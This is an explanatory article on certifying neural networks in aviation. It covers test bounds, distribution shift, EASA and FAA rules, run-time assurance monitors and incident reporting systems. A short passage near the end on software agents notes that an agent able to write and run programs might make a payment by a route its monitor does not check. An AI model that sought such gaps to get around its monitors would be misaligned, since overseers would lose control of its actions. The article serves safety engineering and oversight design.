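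Some bounds use the training images instead of a separate test set. The simplest of these bounds must hold for every model that training could have produced. A small network with 100,000 weights, each stored in eight bits, has 2^800,000 possible settings. With 10,000 training images, the same calculation gives a margin of over 500 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. More refined methods give smaller margins, but it is much easier to get a usable figure with a separate test set.

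Even that figure is modest by aviation's standards. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare, but even an error-free test on 10,000 images would only show that the error rate is below about one in 2,000 images, and a camera takes many images in an hour. The rest of the system would have to prevent nearly all of the network's errors from causing aircraft failures.

EASA adopted its objective before there was a settled way of meeting it. In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, EASA left the methods of compliance to be completed from later work, in particular the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis carried out this two-year study with EU research funding. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement of the final report, the project aimed to identify concrete means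 of compliance for learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that it investigated practical ways of demonstrating the bounds in LM-04. A bound of this kind assumes representative data, so a manufacturer has to establish representativeness separately, however good those methods are.

### When the images come from somewhere else

Suppose the detector's 10,000 test images show only clear daytime approaches. It gets 1% of them wrong, so its bound is 2.5%. In January, a tenth of the images it receives show snow, and it gets half of those wrong. Its error rate is now

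0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

which is more than twice the bound. On a day when every runway is white, the rate is 50%. Hoeffding's inequality is still true, but it concerns the error on clear days. A larger test of the same kind would not help. With a million images from clear days, the margin would shrink to 0.15 points and the error in January would still be 5.9%.

A bound can allow for a change of distribution if somebody knows how large the change is. Let P be the distribution that the test images came from and Q the one in service. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The detector is wrong" is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than this distance. With 99% confidence,

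error in service ≤ ê + ε + TV(P, Q).

If a tenth of the images in service show snow and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 12.5%. The true figure, 5.9%, is below that. If all the images in service show snow, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The manufacturer also needs to know the distance in advance, which requires knowing how often its aircraft will meet snow. If it knew that, it could collect snowy images and test on them.

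Cima and colleagues accept this limit, calling a check that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Learning assurance therefore also requires that somebody describe the conditions of use well enough to sample them, and that the aircraft stay within those conditions or detect that it has left them.

### Where the rules stand

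EASA has so far not applied its method to the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Initially, it will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples and will not accept learned components at DAL A or B. Manufacturers also cannot assign a network a lower level on the grounds that it is a small part of a larger system. Under these limits, the runway detector could advise a pilot but could not be the only guide for an automatic landing.

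EASA issued guidance in a December 2021 concept paper for AI that assists people (Level 1), and extended it in March 2024 to teams of people and AI (Level 2). The agency described the objectives in the 2024 issue as usable but not definitive. It can apply them to individual projects through special conditions until formal rules exist. EASA (2026) put a proposed third issue out for ten weeks of comment, ending on 12 August 2026. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation (Level 3), including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

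EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the 2025 notice closed in March. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second notice.

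The rules will need an industry standard to supply detailed methods, much as DO-178C does for software. The committee's draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and its first issue covers only frozen, supervised models up to DAL C. Committee members were working through about 1,800 comments from a ballot that ended in April 2025 and hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues had reported EASA's concern that the standard might come too late to support its rulemaking, and the delay has made that more likely.

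The first approvals are late as well. Daedalean has been seeking certification from EASA and the FAA for two DAL C systems that detect other aircraft by camera, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of the year. PilotEye was still going through the process in October, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gives a later estimate from EASA's AI programme manager, who said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. No approval appears to have been announced by October. Until one is, nobody outside these projects can tell how much evidence EASA requires, or whether manufacturers can afford to produce it.

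### Is a good process evidence of a good product?

The FAA objects that the draft standard emphasises process over the finished model. The committee had been more optimistic, claiming in SAE Update (2024) "robust backing" for its results from several regulators, including the FAA.

The committee set out its case at an FAA meeting in August 2025, in slides that address the objection but are not presented as a reply to it. Engineers must still assess what happens if the function fails, and they may not use the standard if that assessment calls for DAL A or B. They set system-level requirements for the model's performance and the quality of its data, and the number of objectives depends on the effect of a failure. SAE International and EUROCAE describe this as a performance-based approach, in which safety means meeting performance thresholds with an accepted amount of error. A deployed model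 is then ordinary software, which is qualified only if it is correct.

This answers part of the objection. The W-shaped process includes two rounds of tests on the model, one of them after it is converted for flight. EASA also prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software and to concentrate on the fixed model it produces. But "correct" has a weaker meaning here than for a landing-gear warning. A detector that marks the wrong strip in 1% of images is correct if its requirements allow 1%, and whether it meets that threshold depends on the images in the test.

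A better argument for examining the process follows from the conditions on Hoeffding's inequality. An assessor can trust evidence about a learned model only as far as the evidence about how its developers sampled the data. Suppose two detectors each score 99% on 10,000 images. One team tested its detector at airports it had kept out of training, while the other shuffled frames from the same flights into both the training and test sets. Only the first team's score is a fair estimate of performance at a new airport. An assessor could tell the two cases apart from the data records, but not from the finished networks and their scores alone.

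The FAA implicitly accepts some of this, since it wants applicants to demonstrate data completeness, among other things. The two regulators therefore disagree less about which evidence is relevant than about how much each kind should count. Still, Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose companies would have to pay, warn that the disagreement may force manufacturers to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning off aircraft altogether.

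Neither kind of evidence protects against a condition that nobody thought to include. If the requirements for the runway detector omit snow, the data can match them perfectly and the converted model can pass every test even though nobody has checked a snowy approach.

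## The view that safety must come from what surrounds the model

Engineers who can't be sure what a network will do in snow can still try to build an aircraft that stays safe when the network is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in safety-critical computing, argue for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). They would trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler "guards", at least one of which engineers can build and check by conventional methods. They contrast this with trying to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and testing, as most learning assurance does. They see the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and think many systems need some of both.

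### Why they do not rely on the model

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument depends on what engineers know before they start testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for another n hours without failing are about even. But if a thorough examination of the design has made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours justify expecting about 10n more without a failure. A manufacturer can therefore build confidence in stages. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to begin. The first year's flying then supports the second year's, as long as conditions stay the same.

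The initial confidence comes from understanding why a design works in every circumstance it might meet. Engineers cannot get that understanding of a learned model, so they are left with the even odds. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers have to assume learned components contain faults and prevent those faults from causing accidents, rather than rely mainly on keeping faults out.

This conclusion applies to functions that must almost never fail. It applies strongly to a runway detector that guides an automatic landing, but weakly to one that only advises a pilot, for which testing alone may be enough.

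A guard's specification is also less demanding than the model's. The requirement "keep the wheels on the pavement" is exact, unlike "find the runway", and a conventional program can check it if it has the aircraft's position.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, also looks beyond the individual component, but for a different reason. Many accidents happen even though every part meets its requirements, because the parts interact in ways nobody anticipated. A broken part can also set off such an interaction, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Bloomfield and Rushby include among their examples. False readings from one sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, so an accurate network does not guarantee it.

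Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the losses that engineers want to prevent. The engineers then examine each command that one part of the system can give another, and ask what would happen if it did not come, came when it should not, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. Suppose a guard can halt a taxiing aircraft. If the guard fails to halt it when needed, the aircraft may end up on the grass. If the guard halts it needlessly, the aircraft may be left on a runway where another is about to land.

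A guard can create hazards of its own, so engineers have to analyse it along with the rest of the system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) does this for a neural network that flies an autonomous wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft. The guard intervenes to prevent a collision or to keep the wingman inside a permitted area. The proposed test aircraft also carries a safety pilot who can take over at any time.

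### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to control research from 1998 and 2001 that proposed protecting a high-performance controller with a simple, well-assured one. The American standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The revised edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit some piloted aircraft.

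In one example, a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. The network is the unassured function, meaning nobody has shown that it meets the usual standards, yet it steers the aircraft nearly all the time. An input manager checks the data that the safety monitor will use, rejecting impossible values and readings that contradict one another. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and motion with a threshold the designers worked out in advance. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor signals a switch to disconnect the network and connect a recovery function, such as a program that applies the brakes. The monitor may return control to the network once the aircraft is safely back inside the threshold.

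The threshold has to be well inside the limit it protects. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is already unsafe because no available action can stop it in time.

For the aircraft, suppose that the wheels leave the pavement when its centre is 18 metres from the centre line. It is rolling at speed v and drifting away from the line at an angle θ. The monitor, switch and brakes take a time t to act, after which the brakes reduce the speed at a constant rate b. If the aircraft continues in a straight line, the sideways distance it covers before stopping is

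s = (vt + v²/2b) · sin θ.

At 20 metres per second (about 39 knots), with a drift of 5 degrees, a reaction time of one second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, s is (20 + 100) × 0.087, or about 10.5 metres. The monitor must therefore act when the aircraft is 7.5 metres from the centre line. If its position estimate could be wrong by 2 metres, it must act at 5.5 metres.

At 10 metres per second, the aircraft would drift about 3 metres before stopping, so the threshold could be about 15 metres from the centre line. At 30 metres per second, it would drift 22 metres, so even a threshold at the centre line would not be early enough. The recovery function would have to steer as well as brake.

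ASTM therefore allows thresholds that change with conditions. It advises designers to set them so that false alarms are acceptably rare, and to prevent rapid switching back and forth between the network and the fallback. It also requires designers to work out where the protection applies. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each monitor can detect trouble, and R₁, R₂ and so on are those in which each recovery function can deal with it, the system's coverage is

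(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

At least one monitor and at least one recovery function must work. The designer must keep the aircraft out of any condition where this does not hold. In the braking example, those conditions would include rolling at 30 metres per second with a drift of 5 degrees.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who include an FAA software specialist, explain that the guard needs the same assurance level that the function itself would have needed. If a steering failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A. They are easier to assure than the network because they are simpler and do not depend on how it works. ASTM also warns designers not to use a guard to make up for a badly designed function. A poor network would trigger the fallback often, and the fallback could fail each time.

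### A guard for fighter pilots

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has already saved lives. It protects pilots who have passed out or become disoriented and are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system.

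In ASTM's account of Auto GCAS, the pilot is the unassured function. According to AFRL, the monitor uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery at the last instant. It waits that long because Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose, and a monitor that took the controls too early would interfere with their work.

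Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both counts are undated and come from organisations that developed the system, but they are still good evidence that it works, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little other chance of surviving. Neither count includes the times when the system acted needlessly or too late, so they don't give a failure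 rate.

Auto GCAS would do the same job if a neural network were flying the aircraft, so it is an encouraging precedent for learned flight controllers. But its task is unusually well suited to a monitor, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it beforehand, pulling up is nearly always the right response, and the monitor does not have to recognise anything in an image.

### Guards around a taxiing network

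Boeing's experimental taxiing system is more like the runway detector. It uses a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centre line from camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tried to improve the network itself. They used a flight simulator to search for failures, then retrained the network on what they found. This eliminated several failure cases, though an unknown number may remain. Networks for this task can be large. A similar one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

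An engineer at Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes an attempt to put guards around Boeing's network. Three monitors estimate the sideways distance without using it:

- The preferred monitor calculates the distance from GPS velocity.
- A conventional vision program finds the centre line by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS estimate.
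- An inertial monitor adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations if the other two are unavailable.

A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The manager bases this command on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, as in the calculation above, gives the network time to improve its estimate, and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. Another monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, which helps determine when normal operation can resume.

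To test the monitors, the team deliberately used a poorly trained network, which had learned only from morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. At noon, they also ran a network trained only on afternoon images. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer illustrates the results with pictures but doesn't report how many runs there were, or how often the monitors failed to intervene or stopped the aircraft needlessly. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* accordingly calls the work a demonstration of how such technologies could ensure safe operation.

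The demonstration shows that a guard can protect against distribution shift without anyone measuring the shift. GPS readings do not depend on the angle of the sun, so the GPS monitor works equally well whether the network's error comes from afternoon light or from a cause nobody has thought of. However, the monitors only estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, so if the network missed a vehicle parked on the line, all three would still indicate that the aircraft was correctly positioned.

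### When the guard has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the main difficulty. A guard needs a picture of its immediate surroundings and rules for predicting what will happen next. Engineers can usually write the rules, which are largely physics. The picture is easy to obtain if the task is to keep a drone inside a permitted area, because an ordinary navigation system supplies the position. But to avoid pedestrians or parked vehicles, the guard has to recognise them, which may require machine learning. If the picture is wrong, the guard can give the wrong answer even with perfect rules.

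Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two before settling briefly on a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the car never established her path. It had cameras, radar and laser sensors, so the failure lay in how the software combined their data. Newer methods are better, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure them.

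A simple emergency-braking system needs less perception, but it addresses only some hazards and intervenes abruptly. Designers therefore have to give up capability to get a guard they can assure. Cofer likewise questions whether monitors and fallbacks will be easier to verify than the network.

An unassured guard may add less protection than an assumption of independent failures suggests, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. If the model and the guard each fail once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses. But if 1% of the model's failures happen in conditions that also defeat the guard, both fail together about once in a million uses, which is a hundred times as often.

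Engineers cannot settle by testing whether the guard catches the model's failures often enough. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, the guard would have to catch about 30,000 of them in a row. If the model fails once per 10,000 uses, that would take about 300 million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but say that nobody can validate the assumption that their failures are independent, which is needed to multiply their failure probabilities.

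### Dissimilar sensors and layered guards

Dissimilar sensors remove some of the shared causes of failure. Snow on the centre line could mislead both the taxiing network and the conventional vision monitor, but the GPS and inertial monitors would still work. The three cameras in Paul and colleagues' runway alignment system offer less protection, because the same snow would affect all of them. The GPS monitor depends on a database of runways, however, so it can be wrong even in perfect visibility if the database is out of date.

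Layered guards avoid the need to multiply failure probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby take their model from nuclear power stations, which have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that corrects departures from a safe range, and a shutdown system. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system, so nobody has to prove that the limitation system fails independently of it. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which is useful because they are expensive and disruptive. An aircraft could similarly have a learned guard that intervenes early and gently, backed by a simple, fully assured guard.

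The middle layer could learn when to intervene. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) reports that a learned switching rule consistently performed better in experiments than one designed by people. If such a rule were the last safeguard, however, its developers would again have to assure the safety of a learned component. Layering works only if the last safeguard does not rely on learning, and for many perception tasks nobody has built such a safeguard.

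Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it does not need to recognise other traffic. They also propose using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with an assured detector to select the right one. The makers of the runway detector could restrict it to runways with radio landing aids and use those aids as the monitor. This would be safer but would exclude the airports where a camera would be most useful.

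The fallback can be a harder problem than the monitor. A train with a fault can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. During an approach, the detector's fallback could be to climb away and try again, if the aircraft has enough height and fuel. After touchdown there may be no such option, for example when Paul and colleagues' design loses all steering data.

For an experimental cargo drone, the German Aerospace Center chose a fallback that ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. That is acceptable only because nobody is on board. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe an autopilot that learns in flight. It has an automatic fallback, with the pilot as a second one, an arrangement that assumes the pilot is ready to take over.

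### Systems that act through software

The same structure can protect a system whose actions are entirely digital. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples of AI with a specific function include agents that make travel arrangements. The monitor could be a conventional program that checks every payment against a spending limit and a list of approved sellers, and the fallback could be to hold the payment and ask the customer. The monitor can catch a mistake after the purchase if the ticket is refundable for a day, but it has to check a nonrefundable ticket before the agent buys it.

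The parallel with aviation is weaker where there is no equivalent of flight mechanics. Engineers can calculate from an aircraft's position and speed whether it can still recover, but they have no such equation for an email, whose effects depend on what its readers do. A spending limit is easy to enforce, but a rule against misleading the customer requires a judgement about language, probably by another learned model, so the guard has the same difficulty as one that must recognise pedestrians.

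Bloomfield and Rushby add that analysts can anticipate the hazards of a system with one function, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every task and setting in which someone might use it. A monitor's coverage is also harder to establish. An aircraft cannot hit the ground without first losing height, which Auto GCAS measures, but an agent that can write and run its own programs may be able to make a payment by a route the monitor does not check.

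## The view that reporting and investigation are what transfer best

Requirements, training data and guards all depend on what engineers can foresee. Aviation also has institutions for finding what engineers missed, and some people think these are its most useful lesson for AI. James Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, makes this case in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). He compares AI companies to the early aircraft makers. Nearly all AI companies are trying to make their products safe, but each seems to be working alone and mostly in response to past mistakes. Higgins wants companies, regulators and academics to pool their reports and data to find hazards earlier.

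Reporting and investigation start from what went wrong, so how the system was built matters less. In 2017, an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the pilots reported the mistake themselves and explained that the taxiway lights were the only ones they could see. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Their report exposed a hazard that could have misled other crews. The same hazard might also have misled a camera-based runway detector trained on lit runways, and a pilot could have reported that error without knowing anything about neural networks.

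### NASA's confidential reporting system

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). In April 1976, NASA and the FAA created one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

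Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report incidents or hazards to ASRS. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, which AOPA describes as a buffer between the people who report lapses and those who police aviation. Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

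- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

This is how a just culture works in practice: people get protection in exchange for information.

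Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, removes the remaining identifying details, including the date and time, and destroys the original. Cases that analysts have examined in depth go into a public database. In 2012, the programme's director told NBAA, the business aviation association, that ASRS had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

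ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, bringing its total to 2,068,784. By then it had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA has no authority to fix problems itself, so it sends these alerts to organisations that can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area of pavement for one in use. Reports to ASRS also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight.

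The number of ASRS reports depends on how many flights there are and how willing people are to report, so it does not measure safety. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how often it occurs.

### Accident investigation and pooled data

After an accident, aviation separates the investigation from decisions about punishment and compensation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline and the manufacturer. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them.

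The FAA can make changes compulsory. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, credits aviation's institutions with turning one operator's failure into mandatory changes for all the others, and wants robotaxi companies to learn from accidents collectively the same way. Investigators sometimes search for years to get the evidence. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years looking for the fuselage.

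Airlines also look for problems in flights that ended safely. Higgins explains that analysts now use data from every flight, including thousands of measurements from recorders that were once used only after accidents. They might notice that aircraft are approaching a particular runway too fast or poorly aligned. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines such data across companies. By 2018, its contributors accounted for 99% of US air carrier operations.

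One ASIAS project concerned terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. Pilots reported that some warnings seemed wrong or overcautious, and they were becoming less inclined to heed the warnings. ASIAS analysts worked out which conditions set off the needless ones. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of industry, labour and government organisations, then developed two changes, and pilots reported fewer needless warnings. Engineers could use the same method to tune a neural network's monitor, since pilots would notice needless interventions even if the designers had not predicted them.

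CAST's members agreed early that airlines would not compete on safety. They had adopted more than 100 safety measures by 2018. Commercial UAV News reports that in 2026 CAST became one of several groups whose work the new US Aviation Safety Team is meant to coordinate.

Each airline's safety management system (SMS) assigns responsibility for acting on such information. The airline must look for hazards, assess the risks, introduce controls and check whether they work. It must also name an executive accountable for safety and let employees report concerns confidentially. In one FAA example, an aircraft's tail struck the runway during an abandoned take-off. The airline traced the problem to an uneven distribution of passengers, so it changed its procedures and required flight attendants to check where people were sitting. The FAA then assessed whether the new process worked.

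Under an SMS, an airline must also analyse risks when it changes its operations, for example by adding a new aircraft or route. An airline that adopted the runway detector could use this process to decide where crews should rely on the detector, then revise those decisions as reports came in.

### How much of the improvement came from learning from failure?

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so the figure does not isolate CAST's effect. There was no similar group of airlines outside the programme for comparison, and safety might have improved without it.

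The headline of Ma's 2025 Fortune article describes the longer trend as an "aerial version of Moore's Law", after the steady exponential improvement in computer chips. If the risk had already been halving every ten years, it would have fallen by 50% without any new programme. An 83% fall leaves 17% of the original risk, so CAST and everything else new in that decade would have cut the other 50% by about two-thirds.

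Fatal accidents are also so rare that chance can make a percentage change in their number uncertain. In a hypothetical case where they fell from twelve to two between equal periods of flying, the drop would be 83%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true drop would run from about 25% to 98%.

The kinds of accidents that people had studied became less common, which is better evidence that studying them helped. *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 review by Congress's audit office, found that a government initiative called Safer Skies was addressing problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. The FAA later credited CAST and the other changes with virtually eliminating several traditional causes of accidents, including flying a working aircraft into the ground. But much of the credit for preventing those crashes belongs to terrain warning equipment,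 which engineers had to design and certify. Reporting showed where the equipment was needed and how to improve it.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. There had been plenty of warning. Shepardson, a Reuters journalist, cited an NTSB count of more than 15,000 incidents near the airport since 2021 in which airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally.

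The NTSB found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time. Local controllers had raised concerns about the area, but the FAA did not act on their recommendations. The Army had no programme for monitoring the flight data of helicopters near major airports. The NTSB's statement of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data.

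According to the Washington Examiner, the board also heard that the FAA had mostly examined the encounters one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Staff in its air traffic organisation feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. The FAA had reporting systems and a policy against punishing honest mistakes, but these did not ensure that people felt safe reporting or that anyone looked for a pattern across the encounters.

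Attitudes toward speaking up can differ even within one agency. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in another part of the FAA, the Office of Aviation Safety. The office's officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up. But only 37% of staff responded, and the committee regards such surveys mainly as a way to start conversations about safety.

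The collision is a reason not to treat a database of a learned system's incidents as a safety measure in itself. If crews reported the runway detector's mistakes but reviewers closed each case because the pilot had landed safely, everyone might miss that most of the mistakes happened in snow.

### How much warning a learned fault gives

Reports from service can reveal conditions that testing misses. Suppose an unusual pattern of snow and light, which occurs once in a million approaches, makes the detector mark a taxiway. A test programme of 3,000 approaches would have a 0.3% chance of encountering it, while a fleet making 10,000 approaches a day would do so about every 100 days. If crews noticed and reported half of these errors, the first report would arrive after about 200 days on average.

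Engineers would also learn more from one report of a network's mistake than they usually do from a report of a pilot's mistake. When one pilot misreads the lights, the next may read them correctly. Copies of a frozen network all make the same mistake, so one report would reveal a fault in the whole fleet.

Whether the report comes before an accident depends on what the error does. Let q be the probability that an error causes an accident, and r the fraction of harmless errors that crews report. If nobody fixes the fault, the average number of reports before the first accident is

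r(1 − q)/q.

If pilots check the detector's output and only one error in a hundred leads to an accident, then q = 0.01. With r = 0.5, there would be an average of about 50 reports before the first accident. If the detector controls an automatic landing and half of its errors lead to accidents, the average falls to 0.5 reports. If every error leads to an accident, no reports give warning of the first one.

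Reporting therefore works best where a mistake is usually survivable and someone can notice it. It adds the most evidence for advisory systems, which already need less before approval, and the least for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) accordingly calls for less reliance on investigating safety after accidents, and for manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it comes into broad use.

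The same committee still considers learning from incidents essential. It recommends that an independent body analyse their causes and that regular processes enforce upgrades of deployed systems. Developers would have to report near misses as well as crashes whenever a learned system had misinterpreted its surroundings. The 2024 study gives a further reason to monitor new aviation technology after approval. Boeing's engineers put more powerful lithium-ion batteries in an otherwise well-understood aircraft, and some of the batteries overheated in service. The National Academies committee expects larger changes to leave more gaps in knowledge that only experience will reveal.

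### Investigating a fault with no broken part

An investigator who finds a cracked bolt can often explain the accident and identify other aircraft with the same type of bolt. When a neural network wrongly marks a taxiway, there is no broken part to find. The computer is working, the weights are the ones the manufacturer approved, and the error may come from thousands of those weights acting together. Investigators would instead have to look for the conditions that produced the error.

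A frozen network is in one way easier to investigate than a pilot, because investigators can run it again. They could give it the recorded image, confirm that it marks the taxiway, and then alter the image one feature at a time. If the mark moved to the runway when they removed the snow, snow would be a likely cause, but not a proven one, since the editing itself might have changed how the network responded. Pooled data would then help them test the explanation on real images from other snowy approaches.

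Without the recorded image, they might never reproduce the error. If they flew the same approach a week later, the sun would be at a different angle and some of the snow might have melted. A chatbot's errors can also be hard to reproduce because its word choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer the next time.

Fixing a learning system is also less certain than replacing a bolt. Developers can add snowy images and retrain the runway detector, but the fault may return in another form. The National Academies' 2025 committee suggests that experts regularly revise and randomise the test scenarios to reflect recent failures, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by correcting only the known cases. For the runway detector, experts might vary the snow, the light and the airport.

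### What investigators would need to know

A commentator in Fortune has called for a "flight data recorder" for AI systems. For the runway detector, investigators would need at least the following.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the code that prepares its images | Run the software that was flying, and find other aircraft that have it |
| Images from the camera and as they entered the network | Reproduce the error and rule out a fault in the camera or image processing |
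| The network's output and any confidence score | Check that the rerun matches what happened in flight |
| Position, time, weather, airport and crew actions | Reconstruct the events and search for similar flights |
| Monitor readings, alarms and any switch to the fallback | Find out whether the guard detected the problem and responded correctly |

The recorder should save images from a random sample of ordinary approaches, as well as whenever the monitor raises an alarm or the pilot disconnects the detector. Saving images only after alarms and disconnections would use less storage, but it would miss plausible mistakes that nobody notices. Analysts can use the random sample to estimate how often the detector makes such mistakes.

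To protect people who report to ASRS, NASA deletes the date and time and destroys the original report, which would make it hard to find the matching images and software version. A reporting system for learned components would need to keep the technical record but separate it from the person's name. That may be difficult when only one flight landed at a small airport that morning, since anyone with the schedule could work out who was flying.

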